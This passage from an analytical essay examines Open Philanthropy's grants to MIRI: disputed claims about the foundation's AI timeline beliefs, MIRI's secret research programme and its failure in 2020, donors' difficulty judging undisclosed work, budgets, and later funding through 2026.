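Neither report was public when Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI in February 2020. That May, Karnofsky wrote that three reports on when transformative AI might arrive were still in progress. His *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* later listed Cotra's draft as public. It also listed a different Carlsmith report, on how much computing power would match the human brain. Open Philanthropy was still planning to publish on the risks of AI in 2021. Committee members could have held similar views earlier, or seen drafts. But if the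 staff Yudkowsky remembers were talking about the finished reports, the conversation took place after the 2020 award.

Several people disputed Yudkowsky's description of what Open Philanthropy and its circle believed. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that in about 2017 many people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff, had expected advanced AI within 10 to 20 years. He had the impression that people around the foundation generally expected it sooner than Cotra's report estimated. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought Yudkowsky overstated his case but was right about the direction in which their beliefs differed from his own. Cotton-Barratt saw the reports as honest attempts to work out the answers in public. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't doubt their earnestness, but thought Open Philanthropy had underestimated how hard it is to keep beliefs from drifting towards what funders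 and friends want to hear.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, another Open Philanthropy grantee, accepted "~30 year median timelines" and a risk of about 10% as a fair summary of the foundation's position around 2020. But they thought these estimates had made little difference to grants for technical research, because funders usually want to prepare for the possibility that AI comes soon and is very dangerous, where they expect to have the most influence. The researcher also remembered someone at Open Philanthropy refusing to share a belief in case grantees adapted to it. This seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's memory, although different staff may have behaved differently.

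The claim also fits poorly with the timing of the grants, at least for 2020. If Open Philanthropy already held these beliefs, it made its largest grant to MIRI despite them. A long timeline might even have helped MIRI, since the 2016 advisors had thought Agent Foundations especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI soon. A low estimate of the risk would have counted against all AI safety work, including MIRI's. Yudkowsky could still be right that MIRI would have received more from a funder that shared his views, or that these beliefs mattered more after 2020.

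## What MIRI said about its money, plans and results

While Open Philanthropy was publishing less about why it funded MIRI, MIRI was also publishing less of its research. But MIRI kept writing yearly updates and fundraising posts, which describe its plans, its spending and how its leaders thought the work was going.

### The 2017 research directions

In 2017 MIRI started a second research programme alongside Agent Foundations, based on ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares (2018) described the new programme in a long update in November 2018 but left out the technical details.

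Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the numbers inside a system until it does well at a task. Nobody has to understand how the finished system works. MIRI wanted a different basis for building capable systems, one that people could understand and direct from the start. It also wrote software, much of it in Haskell, to test its ideas about alignment.

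The aim was what MIRI called deconfusion, or being able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares gave the example of infinity, which confused him at ten as much as it had confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By 20 he had learned the clearer concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He thought people were still confused in this way about how to aim a powerful AI at a goal.

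The new programme was unlikely to win over the advisors who had doubted the relevance of Agent Foundations. Soares wrote that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't like the new work either, and he guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in it. But the programme increased the amount of money MIRI could use, because MIRI believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could help with it. Until then, MIRI had only known how to speed up its research by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician.

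### Why MIRI stopped publishing most results

In the same update, Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". New results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

One worry was that a better theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares thought it was very hard to predict whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation by replacing a single number with an upper and a lower bound. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so something like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory alone can't identify a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can.

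The worry also made researchers hold back from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Soares added that writing up early ideas took time, and that outsiders who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood their point.

He expected the policy to make it substantially harder to hire people, get scientific feedback and raise money. MIRI could accept these drawbacks partly because money had become less scarce, probably owing in part to Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant and a fundraiser that brought in $2.5 million at the end of 2017. If so, Open Philanthropy's support helped MIRI accept the drawbacks of a policy that made the organization harder to evaluate.

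### How donors judged private research

MIRI wrote in *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* that several donors had complained, some because they disagreed with the policy itself and others because they felt they no longer had the information to compare MIRI with other charities. MIRI noted that a 2019 review of alignment research had prominently raised the same concerns.

The reviewer had given to MIRI for many years but decided not to in 2019, because of MIRI's secrecy and its already large budget. The reviewer accepted that some research might be too dangerous to publish, and didn't want researchers to reveal it just to get funding. But donors can't easily tell a group with important secrets from one that has found nothing worth publishing. A year earlier, the reviewer had suggested that major donors could read the private work and vouch for it to everyone else.

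Open Philanthropy was the obvious donor to check MIRI's research through a private briefing. MIRI had presented logical induction to Dewey and Christiano in confidence in 2016, so it was willing to give such briefings. However, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* doesn't mention one, and neither does the page for the 2020 grant. Committee members may have known about the research in other ways, but nothing published gave small donors reason to treat the grants as a sign that someone had checked it.

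The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants on behalf of donors in effective altruism, gave MIRI $100,000 in April 2020 and explained how it had assessed MIRI despite the secrecy. Helen Toner wrote in the fund's *April 2020* (2020) that MIRI was hard to evaluate because much of its research was private and the rest often didn't fit into an existing discipline. She relied on the team's track record, the quality of some recent hires, and the acceptance of a MIRI paper on decision theory by *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in its field. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant was 77 times as large, but Open Philanthropy published less than Toner did about why MIRI deserved support that year.

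This evidence was limited, because MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. The decision theory paper, which MIRI had first presented in 2017, showed little about how the private programme was going.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper, was a better sign for anyone worried about the relevance of MIRI's work. Its lead author, Evan Hubinger, joined MIRI that year. The paper describes how a trained AI system might pursue a goal that its developers never intended. This problem can arise in deep learning, where the 2016 advisors had thought MIRI's theory least likely to help. But this paper too was separate from the 2017 research directions.

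### Spending and hiring before the 2020 grant

MIRI's spending was already rising fast before Open Philanthropy's largest grant. It spent $2.1 million in 2017, and MIRI (2018) expected to spend about $3.5 million in 2018, a level it had not planned to reach until 2019. It said generous donations in 2017 had allowed it to recruit more widely. MIRI's growth was therefore partly a result of earlier funding, which makes it harder to treat that growth as an independent reason for later funding.

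| Year | MIRI's estimate a year earlier | Spending | Year-end fundraiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | less than $3.5 million | about $3.5 million | $947,000 |
| 2019 | $4.8 million | about $6 million | $601,120 |
| 2020 | $6.8 million | slightly above $7.4 million | none |

Open Philanthropy's payments were about 40% of MIRI's spending in 2018, 38% in 2019 (or 47% if the $540,000 addition arrived that year), and 59% in 2020. So MIRI expanded in 2019 without Open Philanthropy paying a much larger share.

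At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten new research staff in two years. By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth was due in February, which would bring the research team to 20. It planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021 (MIRI 2019). It found most of its recruits through free four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists, and it planned ten for 2020, up from eight in 2019. Its budget for 2020 was $6.8 million, within a range of $6.4 million to $7.4 million.

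Soares reported in the same post that research in 2019 had gone more slowly than he expected, though he had "a sense of steady progress". An example of such progress would be researchers noticing that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results, but expected some "reasonably soon".

MIRI hoped to raise $1 million that December but raised $601,120. Nobody gave more than $100,000. Besides the secrecy, MIRI suggested that donors might have been put off by the low price of the cryptocurrency ether, changes to US tax law, or the feeling that extra money achieved less now that MIRI was bigger. Each year's fundraiser depended heavily on a few large donors, so the drop could have been due to chance. MIRI didn't know how much each of these mattered, and the poor result is only weak evidence that donors had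 lost confidence in its research.

MIRI estimated that it started 2020 with reserves of 1.2 to 1.4 years of spending, or roughly $8.2 million to $9.5 million. Without a new grant from Open Philanthropy, those reserves would have covered 2020, but unless other donors gave more, MIRI would have entered 2021 with only enough money for a few months while trying to hire ten people.

The estimate was $300,000 too high, because the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports work on threats to humanity's survival, gave only half of what MIRI had counted on. Open Philanthropy's new grant was much larger than this shortfall. MIRI announced in April that Open Philanthropy's funding would cover 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021, which implies total spending of about $14.6 million. MIRI had budgeted $6.8 million of that for 2020, leaving about $7.8 million for 2021.

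### The change of course in December 2020

Ten months after the award, MIRI (2020) reported that its 2017 research directions had "largely failed". Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as their main focus. He wasn't sure whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was that MIRI thought the work was moving too slowly to be ready in time for very advanced AI.

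Some of the programme's staff were leaving MIRI, while others were trying to rescue the work or experimenting with something else. MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful about other groups' approaches than before, and had not yet settled on a new plan. They now expected MIRI to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, less than the April figures had implied.

MIRI's other research continued, and MIRI considered two pieces of theory its most interesting public work of the year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner is considering.

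Spending for 2020 came in above the main estimate, largely because MIRI had moved staff out of Berkeley and taken other precautions during the pandemic. MIRI decided not to hold a fundraiser that winter. Its plans were unsettled, and it had already received strong support that year:

- $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy
- $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work
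- about $1.1 million from everyone else

Open Philanthropy therefore provided about 69% of roughly $6.4 million. This is higher than its 59% share of spending because MIRI spent about $1 million more than it took in. By either measure, Open Philanthropy was paying for more than the half of a grantee's budget that it usually treated as a limit. (MIRI may have been quoting its two-year average here, not the exact amount paid in 2020.)

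### Was it a bad grant?

MIRI's accounts of its own work are more useful for facts such as its spending and hiring than for judging the quality of its research. The 2019 reviewer gave little weight to MIRI's admission of slow progress, reasoning that organisations differ more in how optimistically they describe themselves than in how well they are doing.

That is a good reason not to rank charities by their own reports. But MIRI admitted its disappointment while asking for $1 million, when it had an incentive to sound confident. This makes the bad news in the post more believable than the good news, which did turn out to be wrong. Open Philanthropy awarded the grant about two months later, so the committee could have known that the research was behind schedule.

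The failure a year later doesn't by itself show that the grant was a mistake. Hits-based giving allows for many failures, and Dewey had given MIRI's older theoretical work only about a 10% chance of helping significantly. Suppose a funder thinks a grant is equally likely to be a good bet, with a 10% chance of success, or a bad bet, with no chance. If the project fails, the probability that it was a good bet falls only from 50% to about 47%.

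The failure would matter more if a careful reviewer could have predicted it in early 2020, but it isn't clear that one could have. Soares and Yudkowsky knew the work better than any reviewer would have, and Soares still thought in December 2019 that it was on a productive track. But people who have spent years on an idea may be slow to give it up, and few outsiders could challenge them because of the secrecy.

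The size of the grant is a separate question, because a project that is unlikely to succeed can be worth $1 million a year but not $4 million. Answering it would require knowing what else Open Philanthropy could have done with the money. General support also paid for MIRI's workshops and other research, and MIRI could spend the rest on new plans or keep it in reserve.

### Funding since 2020

MIRI soon had much less need of Open Philanthropy's money. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes two large gifts of cryptocurrency that MIRI received in May 2021. An anonymous investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of this a year from 2021 to 2024, and the rest from 2025. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave ether worth $4,378,159, which MIRI (2021) ranked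 as its third-largest contribution, after the anonymous gift and Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant. The two gifts came to almost $20 million, compared with $14.6 million from Open Philanthropy's four general-support grants.

Open Philanthropy seems to have given MIRI comparatively little after 2020. The MIRI entry on the EA Forum (2022), a discussion site for effective altruists, put MIRI's total funding from Open Philanthropy at almost $15 million as of June 2022, and the known grants up to 2020 already account for that. MIRI's later donor list credits Open Philanthropy with about $1.17 million more. The list gives a running total, so it doesn't show when the extra money arrived or what it was for, but the money probably came after June 2022, unless the Forum entry missed a payment.

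MIRI gradually gave up on technical research as its main way of reducing the danger from AI. It began scaling back this research in late 2020 and 2021, and in 2023 it started turning to public communication and policy. By the end of 2024, MIRI believed that its own and others' alignment research had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, and it wanted governments to suspend work on the most advanced AI. Its yearly spending had fallen from a peak of $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, and it expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It didn't know how many of the donors who had funded its alignment research would support the new work.

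In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years (MIRI 2025). Yudkowsky and Soares had published a bestselling book that year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI wanted to expand its communications and policy teams. It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves, against a target of $16 million, so it set out to raise $6 million. It received $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

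Two larger gifts followed early in 2026. An anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to make up the rest of the target, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than Open Philanthropy's whole 2020 grant. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI thanked Moskovitz by name and didn't mention Coefficient Giving, the renamed Open Philanthropy, so his gift isn't evidence that the foundation's staff had changed their minds about MIRI's research, which by 2026 was only a small part of its work.
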